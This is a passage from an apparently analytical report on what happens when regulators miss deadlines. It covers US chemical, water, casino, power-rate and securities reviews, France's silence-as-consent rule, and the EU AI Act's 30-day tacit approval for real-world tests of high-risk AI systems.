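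However, the House draft would undo part of the 2016 reform by weakening what the EPA can do once it decides, while leaving the default unchanged. Missing data alone would no longer justify an order. The agency would also need to find that harm was more likely than not, or that large amounts of the chemical would reach people or the environment. Even then, it could choose not to issue an order.

The Senate draft is less clear about what happens when the EPA misses its deadline. It would sort notices into four tiers and let companies pay accredited outside assessors in return for a faster review, according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Summary of “The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act”*. Freedhoff warned that the draft did not specify whether a company could start production if the review period expired, and that it barred the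 EPA from asking for more time because of its own delays, even after losing staff. Bergeson & Campbell, the law firm where Engler is director of chemistry, reads the draft differently. Its *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) finds only one way for a chemical to reach the market without a completed review, the "stewardship pathway". A manufacturer would assess its own chemical by the EPA's methods and accept enforceable limits on its use. The chemical would stay off the inventory, so anyone wanting to use it for another purpose would need a new review.

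Democrats attacked automatic approval anyway. Senator Alex Padilla argued that a chemical should not reach the market just because a "critically understaffed" EPA had missed a deadline. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse worried that companies could ignore requests for information until the clock ran out. Pausing the clock until they answered would address Whitehouse's objection but not Padilla's. Environmental groups called the draft "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst, 2026, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*).

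Neither draft had become a formal bill by late March, according to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. With elections approaching, Congress put the changes off and extended the EPA's power to charge fees, due to end on 30 September, only until 11 December (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Democrats then won both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027. In November, Aidala (2026, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*) thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not change much else. If the fees lapse, companies filing new notices will have no fee for the EPA to refund when it misses its deadline.

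## Water certificates, casino compacts, power rates and share offerings: restarts, silence, deadlock and shutdown

A regulator may let a deadline pass for reasons that have little to do with its workload. The Interior Department has let casino agreements take effect because it did not want to approve or reject them, and an electricity rule took effect because the commissioners split evenly. In 2025 companies relied on a 20-day deadline to sell shares while the federal government was shut down. States that review dams and pipelines have instead avoided missing a one-year deadline, either by letting applicants withdraw and resubmit their applications or by denying the applications just in time.

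| What needs permission | Who reviews it | Time limit | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dam, pipeline or other project that may discharge into protected waters | The state, before a federal agency decides | At most one year | The state loses its say, and the federal agency decides without it |
| A casino agreement between a tribe and a state | The Secretary of the Interior | 45 days | The agreement counts as approved as far as it is lawful |
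| A change to wholesale electricity rates | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | 60 days | The change takes effect |
| A public sale of shares | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 20 days | The company may go ahead |

### Water certificates: how a state loses its say

Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, anyone who wants a federal licence for a project that may discharge into federally regulated waters must first obtain a state certificate that the project will meet water-quality standards. If the state refuses, the federal agency cannot issue the licence. Any conditions the state attaches, such as a minimum flow of water past a dam, become part of the licence.

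The state must act within a reasonable time, up to a maximum of one year. If it "fails or refuses to act", it waives its power. This default is milder than deemed approval because FERC, which licenses dams that the federal government does not own, must still decide whether to grant the project a federal licence. It can consider the conditions the state wanted, but only as recommendations.

A year is often too short for a state to review a project properly. Edwards (2025) explains in *Village of Morrisville, Vermont v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, an opinion for the D.C. Circuit, that states often need new studies of fish or water quality, especially for a dam that nobody has examined closely since it was last licensed decades ago. If the studies are unfinished when the year is nearly over, the state has to certify the project without them, refuse it or lose its power to decide.

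For decades many states avoided that choice by letting applicants withdraw and resubmit their requests shortly before the year ended. Frances Kelsey's letters had restarted the FDA's clock on thalidomide in a similar way, but here the applicant restarted it.

Applicants went along partly because the alternative was a refusal, but owners of existing dams could also benefit from delay. When a dam's licence expires, FERC must let the owner keep running it on one-year licences under the old terms until FERC decides on a new licence. The old terms usually include fewer environmental conditions, so the owner may save money during the review. A deadline meant to protect applicants does little good when the applicant also prefers delay, and people downstream have no control over the deadline.

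#### The same letter every year

The best-known case concerns a series of dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), the dams' licence was issued in 1954 and expired in 2006. The dams did not meet modern environmental standards, and their owner, PacifiCorp, wanted to close the lower ones rather than pay to modernize them. It asked both states for certificates in 2006.

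In 2010 PacifiCorp, the two states, several tribes, farmers and conservation groups agreed on a plan to close the dams by 2020 if they secured federal money, which never came. In the meantime the states would put their reviews on hold, and PacifiCorp would withdraw and refile its requests so that the year never ran out. It did this with a one-page letter that withdrew the request and resubmitted it unchanged.

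The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation is downstream, was not a party to the agreement. In 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the states had waived their power. FERC called the delay regrettable but refused, reasoning that each letter was a new request with its own one-year deadline. The court disagreed in January 2019, holding that PacifiCorp had never meant to submit a new request and that the states' "deliberate and contractual idleness" was a failure to act. Of the 43 licence applications before FERC when the parties filed their briefs, 27 were waiting for a state certificate, four of them for more than a decade.

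The tribe's victory took away the two states' power to impose conditions on the dams. FERC had argued that a waiver would achieve nothing, because FERC would then have to refuse the licence, and closing the dams would require new state certificates. The court replied that the ruling would at least bring the tribe and FERC back into negotiations. Still, taking away a state's power because it delayed can also weaken protection for the people who complained about the delay.

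#### Who asked for the restart?

After *Hoopa Valley*, the outcome of disputes depended on whether the state had arranged the delay. In August 2019 FERC relied on the ruling to find that New York had waived its power over the Constitution Pipeline, a natural gas project, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Section 401 Water Quality Certification*. FERC also found a waiver where California had explicitly asked a county water agency to withdraw and resubmit its application over five years. In another case, New York had asked an applicant to agree to a different date of receipt. FERC found that this did not extend the deadline, and a federal appeals court upheld that finding.

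The courts have been more lenient toward regulators when the applicant wanted the extra time. Morrisville, a village in Vermont, applied in 2014 to renew its certificate for a hydroelectric project. It withdrew and resubmitted its application twice while it negotiated with the state, and its internal records show that it was weighing the risk of strict conditions if the talks ended early. Vermont then issued a certificate with conditions, which the village challenged unsuccessfully in the state courts. The village argued only after losing there that Vermont had waived its power to impose any conditions by allowing the restarts.

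The D.C. Circuit held in May 2025 that Morrisville had acted on its own and in its own interest, even though the village had some evidence that state officials had suggested the first withdrawal. Vermont's conditions therefore stood. A contrary ruling would have let applicants ask for more time and later use the delay to escape conditions they disliked.

Two months later the same court decided *Nevada Irrigation District v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), about two Californian hydroelectric projects whose 1963 licences had expired in 2013. Each year the applicants withdrew and refiled their requests, and the state water board wrote back to acknowledge the withdrawal, remind them of the missing environmental review and set a new deadline. The court accepted FERC's view that the letters were routine and not evidence of a joint scheme. It added that the board had no obvious reason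 to want delay, since the projects kept running under older and presumably weaker conditions.

This distinction protects states from applicants who change their minds, but it is easy to get around. When the applicant and the state both know the routine, they hardly need an agreement, so the year can run out repeatedly without a waiver as long as nobody in the state government asks for the restart in writing.

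#### Refusals on days 363 and 364

A state can also issue a protective denial, usually "without prejudice", which means the applicant may apply again. The Turlock and Modesto Irrigation Districts, which own two hydroelectric projects on California's Tuolumne River, received two such denials.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January 2018 | The districts request certificates |
| 24 January 2019 (day 363) | The state water board refuses |
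| 22 April 2019 | The districts file substantively unchanged requests |
| 20 April 2020 (day 364) | The board refuses again, for the same reasons |
| July 2020 | The districts file a third time |
| October 2020 | They ask FERC to declare that the board has waived its power |
| November 2020 | They tell the board that they are withdrawing their requests |
| January 2021 | The board grants the certificates anyway, with about 45 conditions |

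The board could not certify the projects at first because FERC had not finished its environmental study and the districts had not begun the one that state law required of them. It said this first refusal was not a judgment on the technical merits. By January 2021 the districts still had not finished their study, but California had changed its law so that the board no longer had to wait for it.

This practice began before *Hoopa Valley*. The board's first refusal came one day before that ruling, and it had refused another applicant for similar reasons in 2018. But the ruling made protective denials more attractive because arranging a restart became riskier.

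In *Turlock Irrigation District and Modesto Irrigation District v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that a state acts on a request when it refuses it. The districts had argued that this would let a state delay a project forever by refusing it once a year. FERC had warned that if only a refusal on the merits counted, an applicant could file too little information and force the state to either certify the project blindly or lose its say. FERC left open whether a long series of refusals might eventually amount to a waiver. In *Commissioner James Danly Statement*, FERC member Danly dissented and would have found a waiver already.

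The court's answer seems right for these districts, since they had not started a study they were responsible for. It is harder to defend when the missing information must come from another government body. Maine turned down a hydroelectric company in October 2022 partly because the state was waiting for a federal fisheries agency's opinion on Atlantic salmon and a further environmental statement from FERC, according to Hall Approved's *Brookfield White Pine Hydro LLC v. FERC*. The one-year limit applied to Maine but did not speed up the federal agencies whose work it needed.

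One advantage of a protective denial over withdraw and resubmit is that it gives the applicant a reasoned decision to challenge in court. A withdrawn request leaves nothing for a court to review. A denial stops a new pipeline, but it does less harm to the owner of an existing dam, because the dam can keep running on its old terms.

#### The EPA's rules in 2026

The EPA's current regulations on section 401 have been in effect since 27 November 2023, according to EPA's *CWA Section 401 Regulatory Requirements*. The state and the federal agency agree on how long the state has to decide, up to a year. If they cannot agree, the state has six months. The period extends automatically, within the one-year limit, if the state's public notice rules require more time or if an event such as a natural disaster or a government closure prevents a decision.

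On 2 December 2026 the EPA announced a replacement for its 2023 rule. According to EPA (2026), states and tribes will no longer be able to ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit requests. One national checklist will define what a request must contain, and a state will need the applicant's agreement to change a certificate it has issued. EPA head Lee Zeldin accused some states of having "weaponized" the process to block projects for reasons unrelated to water. The new rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026), so the 2023 version still applied in early December.

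The ban on states requesting restarts will probably lead to more protective denials. When the agency proposed the ban in January, in *Updating the Water Quality Certification Regulations* (2026), it explained that applicants could still withdraw on their own initiative and that states could still deny certification without prejudice. It had considered a test based on the state's intent, but preferred a clear rule based on who requests the restart. The checklist adds to the pressure on states because, although they can still ask for information that is not on it, the clock will already be running.

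Delay has mostly benefited the owners of old dams, while a waiver benefits any applicant who expects FERC to be less demanding than the state. In both cases a public body remains accountable for the outcome, because a state has to defend its refusals and conditions in court, and after a waiver the applicant still needs a licence from FERC.

### Casino compacts: approval by deliberate silence

Under the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988, a tribe that wants to run a full casino on its land needs an agreement with the state, called a *compact*. The Secretary of the Interior then has 45 days to approve or reject it. If the Secretary does neither, the compact counts as approved, but only as far as it is consistent with the Act.

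Tribal Gaming (2026) describes the 45-day rule as a safeguard against federal foot-dragging. The department has also used it to let compacts take effect without deciding on them. Washburn (2018) reports in *Agency Pragmatism in Addressing Law's Failure* that since 1996 the Secretary had declined more than 75 times to approve or reject a compact, while sending a letter that set out legal objections to parts of it. The officials had evidently read these compacts and chosen not to decide. As the department's Assistant Secretary for Indian Affairs, Washburn himself let 12 compacts in New Mexico take effect this way within a few months, by the count in ICT's *More New Mexico Tribal-State Gaming Compacts Take Effect*.

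Washburn calls this a creative response to a broken law. The Act originally let a tribe sue a state that would not negotiate in good faith, but in 1996 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not authorize such suits. Tribes lost much of their bargaining power, and states could press for terms that the department considered unlawful. A state might insist, for example, on a larger share of casino revenue than the department thinks the Act allows. If the Secretary rejects the compact, the tribe has no casino and must negotiate again with a state that has little reason to offer better terms. If the Secretary signs, other states will cite the approval when they demand the same share. If the Secretary does neither, the casino can open without the department endorsing the terms, and the Secretary can use the letter to warn others about them.

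The tribe gets its compact sooner but with less certainty. The approval covers only the lawful parts, and the department has explained in a letter which parts it doubts. Anyone who wants to challenge the compact, or is considering a loan to the casino, can read that letter.

The department's silence let compacts through in Oklahoma despite strong local opposition. The state's attorney general and legislative leaders objected to two that Governor Kevin Stitt had signed with the Comanche Nation and the Otoe-Missouria Tribe, and litigation was pending. Both still counted as approved after 45 days, according to Southwest Ledger's *Despite pending litigation, two new tribal compacts approved*. Two more followed, with the Kialegee Tribal Town and the United Keetoowah Band of Cherokee Indians, although the legislature never ratified them. These would raise the tribes' fees on some electronic games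 from 6% to as much as 13% if the tribes built casinos in new locations. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Feds Give Tacit Approval 2 More Tribal Gaming Deals*, Matthew Morgan, a tribal gaming leader, called the agreements unlawful and the department's inaction confusing and disappointing. Because the department neither rejected the compacts nor signed an approval, the objectors had to guess what it thought of their arguments unless a letter explained its silence.

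Tribal Gaming considers silence close to the normal route to approval now. A compact between California and the Cher-Ae Heights Indian Community took effect in January 2026 because the Secretary had not acted within 45 days, and several amendments in California and the Pacific Northwest took effect the same way. The department had revised its regulations in 2024 to clarify how it reviews compacts. Clearer standards should have made decisions easier, so the continued silence suggests that officials still see an advantage in not signing.

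The Secretary cannot avoid court review by failing to decide. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit allowed a county to challenge a compact between California and the Buena Vista Rancheria that had taken effect without a decision. Judge Tatel's opinion relied on the condition that a compact counts as approved only to the extent that it is consistent with the Act. The Secretary therefore cannot lawfully let a compact take effect by waiting if signing it would have been unlawful. Minnesota's courts put a similar limit on automatic approval in the case of Breza's wetland, but here Congress wrote the limit into the statute.

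Tribes and states benefit because they get an agreement that the department might otherwise have rejected, and the Secretary avoids a politically awkward signature. The Secretary can still be held accountable in court, but the court has no decision to examine, only a letter criticizing the compact that the department let through. Washburn asks how much weight judges should give such a letter. Relying on it would be odd, since the Secretary could have acted on the objections and did not.

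### Power rates: a tie lets the change through

FERC also supervises prices and market rules for wholesale electricity. Under the notify-and-wait system in section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a utility or grid operator files a proposed change, which takes effect after 60 days unless FERC issues an order accepting or denying it. In 2021, one of the country's most disputed market rules took effect this way after the commissioners split two to two.

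The rule came from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states. Besides paying for electricity, PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for guaranteeing that they will be available when needed. Some plants, including wind farms and nuclear stations, also receive state subsidies, and competitors complained that this let them bid unfairly low. A *minimum offer price rule* addressed this by setting a minimum for their bids. For example, a subsidized wind farm that could have offered its capacity for $20 a unit might have to ask for $60 and so lose the auction.

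PJM had tightened this rule in 2019, according to Legal Planet's *Reviewing Agency Indecision* (2023). It filed a much narrower version on 30 July 2021, and FERC had until 28 September to act. On 29 September, FERC gave notice that its members had disagreed about whether the change was lawful, so it had not acted. Shearman & Sterling's *PJM New Focused MOPR Goes Into Effect by Operation of Law* (2021) reports that Chairman Richard Glick and Commissioner Allison Clements were on one side, and Commissioners James Danly and Mark Christie on the other.

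Opponents of the change needed three of the four commissioners' votes to stop it, while supporters needed only two to let it through. If the law had required FERC's approval, the same tie would have kept the old rule. Supporters therefore had less reason to compromise for a third vote, though a majority order would have given PJM firmer legal ground. Glick said "good riddance" to the old rule, according to RTO Insider. In the same year, a new electricity market in the Southeast also went ahead after an evenly split commission missed its deadline.

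#### How Congress made a non-decision reviewable

If FERC issues no order, the losing side may have nothing to appeal, even though it now faces a new rate. Congress closed this gap in 2018 by adding section 205(g) to the Federal Power Act. When a change takes effect because the commissioners are deadlocked or too few to decide, the law treats the failure to act as an order that people can challenge. Each commissioner must also explain their view in writing.

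The commissioners published their statements in October 2021. Opponents still had to ask FERC to reconsider before they could go to court. FERC also failed to act by the separate deadline for that request, which counted as a refusal. It records the request as "denied by operation of law" on 29 November. The opponents could then sue, having lost twice without a majority ruling against them.

The utility regulators of Pennsylvania and Ohio, and two trade groups for power suppliers, argued that the new rule was invalid. On 1 December 2023 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, held that it could review the deadlock as a final agency action but rejected their challenge, according to Bracewell (2023). Judge Roth described the case as the court's first chance to review such "action by inaction".

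The written statements matter because a judge reviewing an agency's decision normally examines its reasons, and a deadlocked commission has no common reasons. The supporters' statements at least show why half of the members thought the change lawful. The statements also show the public who was responsible. The casino law, by contrast, does not require the Secretary to explain a silence.

Section 205(g) covers only deadlocks and a shortage of commissioners, so it would not obviously help someone harmed by a change that took effect because FERC simply ran out of time. Review is also slow. The new rule had been in force for more than two years when the court ruled.

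Utility Dive reported that the winners included subsidized wind farms and nuclear plants, which could now bid without having their prices raised. Publicly owned utilities also benefited, since the American Public Power Association had long complained that the old rule could interfere with how they supplied themselves from their own plants. Unsubsidized competitors lost protection against low bids. PJM remained responsible for the rule it had proposed, and the four commissioners for their published views.

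### Share offerings: selling while the regulator is closed

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must file a *registration statement*, which describes its business, finances and risks. It may not deliver the shares to buyers until the statement takes effect. Under section 8(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, this happens automatically 20 days after filing.

In ordinary times companies almost never use this rule. They give up their legal right to automatic approval by adding a standard sentence to the cover page, called a *delaying amendment*, which stops the statement from taking effect until the SEC declares it effective. *Corp Fin's Updated Shutdown Guidance* (2025) describes this as the normal practice.

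One reason is that a company going public usually settles its share price at the last moment, when it knows how much investors will pay. The SEC's Rule 430A lets it leave the price out of the registration statement, but ordinarily only if the SEC declares the statement effective. A company relying on the 20-day rule had to file its final price and then wait another 20 days, during which the market could move. A company may also want the SEC's staff to find mistakes before investors do, because it can be liable for them later.

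#### The 2025 shutdown

When the federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, the SEC could no longer review new registration statements or declare them effective. Companies could still remove the delaying amendment from their statements, which would then take effect automatically after 20 days. Many did this during the 2018–19 shutdown, although a lot of them restored the amendment once the SEC reopened.

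On 9 October the SEC's staff removed the main obstacle by letting companies use Rule 430A even when a registration statement took effect automatically. A company could now file a realistic price range, wait 20 days and then set the final price. If the market was poor on day 20, it had 15 business days from then to set the price, according to Davis Polk. Skadden (2025) warned that changing the range during the 20 days still restarted the clock, so a company that changed it on day 15 would have to wait until day 35.

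By mid-November companies had filed more than 900 registration statements during the shutdown, according to Mondaq's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Issues Guidance Following Government Shutdown* (2025). That figure includes filings that kept the delaying amendment, so it does not measure how many companies relied on the automatic rule. Cleary Gottlieb's *Taking the Plunge* (2025) reports that the SEC's leaders publicly endorsed the method and that the stock exchanges were willing to cooperate, with some caveats.

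The effect of a shutdown depends on the wording of the rule that sets the deadline. Under the EPA's 2023 water rule, a government office closure is a reason to extend the deadline. Section 8(a) has no such provision, so the days kept counting while reviewers were off work.

#### What protected the investors

Investors kept their legal protection but went without the staff's questions to companies, which can expose a vague or missing disclosure before anyone buys. Ropes & Gray (2025) stressed that the laws against securities fraud apply however a registration statement takes effect. Winston & Strawn's *Back in Business* advised companies to recheck their statements for important errors or omissions, since the usual liability rules still applied.

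Those rules give the company and its advisers a strong reason to be careful, whether or not an official reads the file. They also suit the harm involved. The SEC decides only whether the company has disclosed what the law requires, not whether its shares are a good investment. If the disclosure is false, a court can order the company to repay investors' losses. That remedy is weaker if the company has already failed, and it would have done little for a child injured by thalidomide.

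The rule most helped companies that might otherwise have missed a good moment to sell shares, along with the banks and lawyers who earn fees from offerings. The companies remained accountable for everything in their statements, and the SEC could still pursue fraud. Nobody could treat the SEC's silence as a sign that its staff had found no problems.

When the SEC reopened in November, its staff had a backlog to clear. Companies that had left out the delaying amendment did not have to add it, so some registration statements could still take effect without review.

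## European law: silence as consent, its exceptions and the AI Act

Most American laws with automatic approval each cover a single kind of permit. In 2006 the European Union made automatic approval the normal result of a missed deadline for a wide range of service businesses, and in 2013 France adopted it as the general rule for requests to public authorities. By 2015 the French state had exempted two-thirds of its procedures. Under the EU's AI Act, a request to test certain AI systems on the public is automatically approved if the regulator does not respond within 30 days, but this rule does not cover the release of frontier models.

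### The Services Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), known as the Services Directive, limits the permits that member countries can demand from businesses such as architects, travel agents and builders. Countries must achieve the directive's aims through their own laws. Under Article 13(4), if the authority does not respond in time, the permit "shall be deemed to have been granted". A country may choose a different default only for "overriding reasons relating to the public interest, including a legitimate interest of third parties".

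The directive requires each authority to set a reasonable period and publish it in advance, but does not specify a number of days. Under Article 13(3), as published by Better Regulation, the period starts only when the applicant has submitted every document. The authority may extend it once if the case is complex, and must explain the extension before the original period ends. It must also acknowledge each application and, where silence counts as approval, tell the applicant so. Article 13 does not require the authority to tell neighbours or competitors.

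Silence as consent looks riskier in light of Article 9, which lets EU countries require a permit only if no milder measure would work, in particular because a later inspection would come too late to be effective. Yet when an authority misses its deadline, a later inspection is the only check left. The public-interest exception therefore has to exclude dangerous cases, so safety depends heavily on how countries use it.

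By 2012 most EU member states had put the rule that silence counts as consent into a general law, though applicants could not always rely on it. In Austria and Slovakia, the general law stated the rule, but it had no effect in a sector until that sector's own law adopted it. Luxembourg excluded waste management and pollution control from the rule. Denmark, France and Sweden had no general rule.

Italy had made silence as consent a general principle of its administrative law, with national exceptions, before it implemented the directive. But regional governments control many of the sectors involved, and their laws did not consistently include the rule, so a business could still have to wait for an answer.

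### France reverses a rule from 1864

For almost 150 years, French law treated silence as refusal. The French Sénat's *La proposition de loi visant à mettre l’administration au service des usagers* (2021), a committee note on a later bill, explains that this originally helped citizens, because the administrative courts could review a decision but could not hear a direct complaint that officials had failed to make one. From 1864, citizens could treat four months of silence as a refusal and challenge it in court. Parliament cut the period to two months in 2000. California's deemed denials, described earlier, also let applicants challenge a failure to decide.

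In 2013 President François Hollande promised a "simplification shock", and the government proposed reversing the rule. In the debate that July, the Sénat heard that silence already meant approval in nearly 400 procedures, including building permits. The new law made approval after two months of silence the general rule. The rule took effect for the state in November 2014, and for local authorities and social security bodies a year later.

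The reform had many exceptions. Portelli and Sueur's review for the Senate, *Bilan d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013* (2015), found that silence still meant refusal in 2,400 of the state's 3,600 procedures.

| Result of silence | State procedures in 2015 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after two months | 730 | Postponing a compulsory civic and defence day; having a child repeat a school year |
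| Approval after a longer period | 470 | Renewing the approval of a vehicle scrapyard |
| Refusal, on grounds listed in the law | 1,800 | Approving a gun dealer; entering a highly sensitive defence site |
| Refusal, because of the type of decision or for "good administration" | 600 | Registering a boat; adapting a course for a disabled student |

In France, similar requests can have opposite results. If a parent asks to move a child to another school partway through a stage of schooling, two months of silence counts as approval. If an older child applies to the preparatory classes for the country's elite colleges, two months of silence counts as refusal. A request for a room in university housing is also refused by silence, but after eight months. In 2015, a citizen had to search 42 decrees to look up the exceptions.

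Later counts give automatic approval a larger share. According to the Sénat's note, the government counted 1,148 procedures with automatic approval in 2019, or 38% of the total. Armand Desprairies, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, counted 1,377 out of 3,009, or 46%. The counts are hard to reconcile partly because no complete list exists, as the government admitted in its report. Judges have also disagreed about which rule applies. In a case about a dairy farm known as the "thousand cows", a court in Amiens held that silence had meant approval, but two higher courts held that it had meant refusal.

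The reform made automatic approval more common. In a 2025 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, Desprairies puts the number of such procedures before the reform at 404, so the reform added almost a thousand. But these figures count types of procedure, not applications, so a procedure that three people use each year counts as much as one that thousands use. They also don't show how often officials miss the deadline. Portelli and Sueur thought the rule made officials answer faster, because they had to avoid accidentally approving something unsuitable or even illegal. That is plausible, but they gave no response times to support it.

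### What France exempts and why

Under the law, silence still means refusal where automatic approval would conflict with France's international and European commitments, national security, civil liberties and constitutional principles, or public order. The government gave permits concerning public health, defence and safety as examples of such exceptions when it presented the reform to the Assemblée nationale (*Séance du 16 septembre 2013*, 2013). Portelli and Sueur add that nobody thought it reasonable to grant refugee status just because officials had not replied.

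Legislators seem to trust automatic approval most when a mistake would do little harm to others. If officials overlook a request to postpone a civic day, the applicant attends later, but overlooking a gun dealer's application may let an unsuitable person start selling weapons. Minor changes to a wireless mast and the sale of a new drug differ in a similar way.

French law still allows silence to approve some things that can cause harm. Silence can approve a building permit, although a bad building can injure people or block a neighbour's right of way. According to the Sénat's note, the rule is workable there because officials only have to check whether the plans comply with the rules. A scrapyard can also pollute, but the example in the table is a renewal, so officials have already approved the operator once. Previous review and clear standards seem to matter as well as the size of the possible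 harm.

Some exemptions have little to do with danger. France exempts most requests for money, such as compensation claims, which protects the public budget but also reflects a practical limit. Silence can remove a legal obstacle, but officials still have to act to pay a claim or arrange extra help for a disabled student. The number of exemptions therefore overstates how many procedures legislators thought too risky for automatic approval.

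The "good administration" ground is harder to defend. Portelli called it vague, and the review recommended reducing the number of exemptions based on it. The government can use it to exempt a procedure by decree, so officials who face a deadline can ask ministers to remove the consequence of missing it. A 2021 bill would have abolished the power to make these exemptions, but the Senate's law committee rejected it, partly because parliament would have had to move a very large number of existing exemptions into statute.

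#### Neighbours and competitors

The committee also worried about people other than the applicant. If officials lose one company's application, it gains a right they may have properly refused a competitor. Neighbours may also learn of an automatic approval too late to challenge it.

In France, if officials would have had to publicize an explicit approval, they must publish the application and the date on which it will count as accepted. A neighbour can then object before the deadline, which California's current law does not guarantee. This protection is only partial, because the office that must publish the notice is the same one that may have lost the application.

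### Restarts and precautionary refusals

French officials can restart the two-month clock just by asking for documents missing from an application. The two months begin again when the last document arrives. If officials write on day 50 and the document arrives on day 60, they get another two months, rather than the ten days or so they would have had left if the clock had paused. Where silence means refusal, the clock only pauses, so an applicant can reach an automatic refusal sooner than an automatic approval.

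According to the Assemblée nationale's report, senators complained that some agencies were asking for extra documents to defeat the rule. They proposed pausing the clock instead of restarting it, but the government persuaded a committee of the lower house to remove this change. The narrower text that the Assemblée nationale adopted in April 2026 would stop officials from restarting the clock over a document that they already held or could get directly from another public body. It would also give them 15 days to publish an application that required publicity, and 15 days to certify an automatic approval when the applicant asked for proof.

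These changes may not be in the final law. Guimbretiere's *Une censure du Conseil constitutionnel qui rappelle l’exigence de dialogue démocratique* (2026), a statement from the CFDT trade union, reports that the Constitutional Council struck out 25 articles of the bill on 21 May. The Council objected to provisions that parliament had added during the debate and that were unrelated to the original bill. The changes on silence were also added late, though they fit the bill's aim of simplifying procedures. AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-403 du 26 mai 2026* (2026) dates the final law to 26 May, so any of the changes on silence that remain should take effect in November 2027.

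The French government has also warned that automatic approval can lead to protective denials, in which officials refuse a request to avoid approving it by default. An owner who plans to give away a family business can ask the tax office to approve its valuation, and senators wanted three months of silence to count as approval. The government replied that protective denials would lead to more lawsuits. It also said that owners often left out information, so automatic approval could lock in too low a value and cost the state tax revenue. The government opposed the change, and its warning about denials was a prediction rather than evidence of what officials had done. Parliament still included a version for small and medium-sized firms in the April 2026 text.

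### Thirty days to test an AI system

The AI Act places strict requirements on *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps the police. Article 60 lets a company test such a system on real people before selling it if the company sends a testing plan to the *market surveillance authority* (the national body that enforces product rules) in the country where the test will take place.

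Article 60(4)(b) requires the authority to approve both the test and the plan. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, if the authority does not answer within 30 days, both count as approved. But where national law does not provide for tacit approval, the company must wait for permission.

Suppose a company wants to test recruitment software in two countries and files the same plan in both on 1 March, but neither authority replies. By early April the company may start in the country that recognizes tacit approval, if it meets the Act's other conditions, but it must keep waiting in the other country.

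Unlike the Services Directive, the AI Act doesn't require a country to justify departing from automatic approval. It also leaves some doubt about what it means for national law to "provide for" tacit approval. France has a general rule that silence means approval, but it exempts decisions that affect civil liberties, as a test of police software might. A French company would need to know whether the rule or the exemption applied. Article 60 also doesn't define an "answer". If a request for more information counts as one, an authority could stop the automatic approval by sending such a request on day 29.

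#### What protects the people in the test

The other conditions apply whether or not anyone at the authority has read the plan.

| Possible problem | What Article 60 requires |
|---|---|
| People do not know that they are part of a test | They must give informed consent. They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted |
| The system makes a bad decision about someone | Qualified people must oversee the test, and must be able to reverse or disregard what the system decides |
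| The test continues indefinitely | It may last six months, and six more if the company notifies the authority and explains why |
| The authority loses track of the test | The company must register it in most cases, and the authority may carry out unannounced inspections |
| Something goes seriously wrong | The company must report it and fix the problem immediately, or else suspend or end the test |
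| Someone suffers damage | The company is liable under the ordinary EU and national rules |

The company must also protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It needs an establishment or legal representative in the EU, so that the authority has someone to pursue. Under Article 76 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the authority may suspend, end or order changes to a test after a serious incident or if it has reason to think the company is breaking the conditions. The authority can therefore still intervene after missing a deadline, whereas the FDA largely lost that power when it missed deadlines for drugs on sale before 1962.

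The protections are weaker for police systems. The company does not need people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must have no negative effect on them and the company must delete their data afterwards. Companies register tests of law enforcement, migration and border control systems in a non-public part of the EU database, so outsiders are least able to notice an unreviewed test in the areas where the state has most power over people.

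Unlike the American 30-day rule for clinical trials, Article 60 requires an ethical review only if another law does. It also sets no limit on the number of participants. A recruitment tool could assess thousands of applicants in six months, and an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse to take part. Their protection depends largely on whether the company can undo the tool's decisions in practice, for example by having a person reconsider everyone it rejected.

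#### The 2026 amendments

Regulation 2026/1744 amended the AI Act in July 2026. *Article 60* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which gives the old and new wording, shows no change to the 30-day rule. The article now also covers AI in toys, lifts and other products under the EU safety laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I. Article 60 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies can probably use it now.

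The amendments created a separate system for products such as cars, aircraft and trains, which come under Section B of the same annex. Under *Article 60a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, countries may allow real-world tests of AI in these products, but the company and the authority must agree on the testing plan. The article does not include the 30-day default, so the authority's silence does not count as agreement.

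It also leaves out the requirement that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which makes sense because nobody can reverse a self-driving car's decision after a crash. Lawmakers may have required agreement for other reasons, since these products already have their own approval systems. Still, the result fits the pattern in French law. The EU accepts silence for tests whose effects the company must be able to undo, and requires explicit agreement where that may be impossible.

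#### Tests of high-risk systems, not releases of frontier models

Article 60 of the AI Act covers a temporary test of a system built for a particular high-risk use. Approval of the test, whether explicit or automatic, does not allow the company to sell the system, which must still meet the Act's requirements for sale.

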